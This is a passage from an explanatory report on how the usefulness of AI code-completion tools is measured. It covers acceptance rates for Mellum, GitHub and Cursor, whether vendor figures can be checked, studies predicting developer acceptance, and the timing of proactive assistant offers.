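| Java | 42 | 49 | 34 | 34 |
| PHP | 31 | 45 | 32 | 31 |
| Go | 37 | 46 | 42 | 38 |

In Go, developers accepted a smaller share of suggestions from Mellum than from the local tool, but more of their code came from completion. Mellum can suggest several lines at once and the local tool only one, and Semenkin and colleagues warn that acceptance rate ignores such differences in length. Pavlichenko and colleagues don't say that users were assigned to the two tools at random, so some of the differences may come from who chose the cloud service.

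In A/B tests of the local tool, the ratio of completed code for Python was 22% with it and 17% without it, and users did not undo or delete significantly more code. The participants had signed up for early versions of the editors, and Semenkin and colleagues acknowledge that such users know the software better than most.

### Which figures outsiders can check

GitHub's gains of 20% and 12% come entirely from its own data. It gives no starting values, numbers of users or confidence intervals, and it describes the comment problem without any measurements. GitHub also reports that the new model beat a small OpenAI model on HumanEval-Infilling, but it identifies that model as GPT-4.1-mini in the text and GPT-4o-mini in the chart description. Cursor's figures also come from its own users.

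JetBrains gives more detail, but the JetComplete scores, the agreement with human raters and the user results all come from private data. Outsiders can download the Mellum models and repeat the public benchmarks, but Mellum compares less well on those. DeepSeek-Coder-5.7B passed 75.5% of HumanEval-Infilling, compared with 53.8% for the preference-tuned Mellum, while on JetComplete Mellum led by 42.7% to 39.6% on exact match. JetBrains prepared JetComplete's gaps with the same tool as Mellum's training examples, so the benchmark resembles the product but also favours Mellum.

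The user data also comes from models that differ slightly from the downloadable ones and were trained on less code. JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) has since announced a larger successor for a wider range of tasks.

### The developer's habits and the moment of the suggestion

An acceptance shows only that a particular developer inserted a particular suggestion, whereas a choice in Copilot Arena compares two completions. Some developers also accept suggestions much more readily than others.

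*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at one technology company. Developers who had accepted more suggestions in the previous week were more likely to accept the next one, as were developers with longer pauses between suggestions. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference.

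The researchers then trained a small network to predict acceptance without seeing the suggested code. It was right 97.3% of the time. Always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, because developers accepted only about one in ten suggestions in the test data (calculated from the published precision and recall). On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92.2% of the time.

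The most useful predictor was the editor version, which the company says is related to the model version. The developer's past acceptance rate was second. These results don't mean that the code is unimportant, because Jiang and colleagues had no measure of whether a suggestion was correct or did what the developer wanted.

Such habits make small A/B tests unreliable. Random assignment balances them between groups on average, but in a group of 62 users, a few who accept nearly everything can noticeably raise the result. De Moor and colleagues therefore treat each user, rather than each suggestion, as one observation when they test for significance.

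Frequent acceptance may also be a sign of inattention. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 55 programming students solve a problem with a completion tool that sometimes suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as `count--` where the student needed `count++`. Students who more often pressed Tab to accept suggestions also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Part of that correlation arises because the wrong lines count towards both rates. The students' Tab acceptance rate barely correlated with how many tests their finished programs passed (−0.10). Professional developers may be more careful, but the study shows that people can accept many suggestions without checking them well.

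Timing also affects how developers respond to suggestions. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers using a JetBrains assistant that offered unrequested advice on code quality. The developers engaged with 52% of offers made just after they had committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history) and dismissed 62% of offers made after they had declined an AI edit.

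These offers opened a chat panel, so the percentages don't apply to completions at the cursor. The offers also differed in more than timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit it offered more help to someone who had just turned some down. Isolating the effect of timing would require offering the same advice at both moments.
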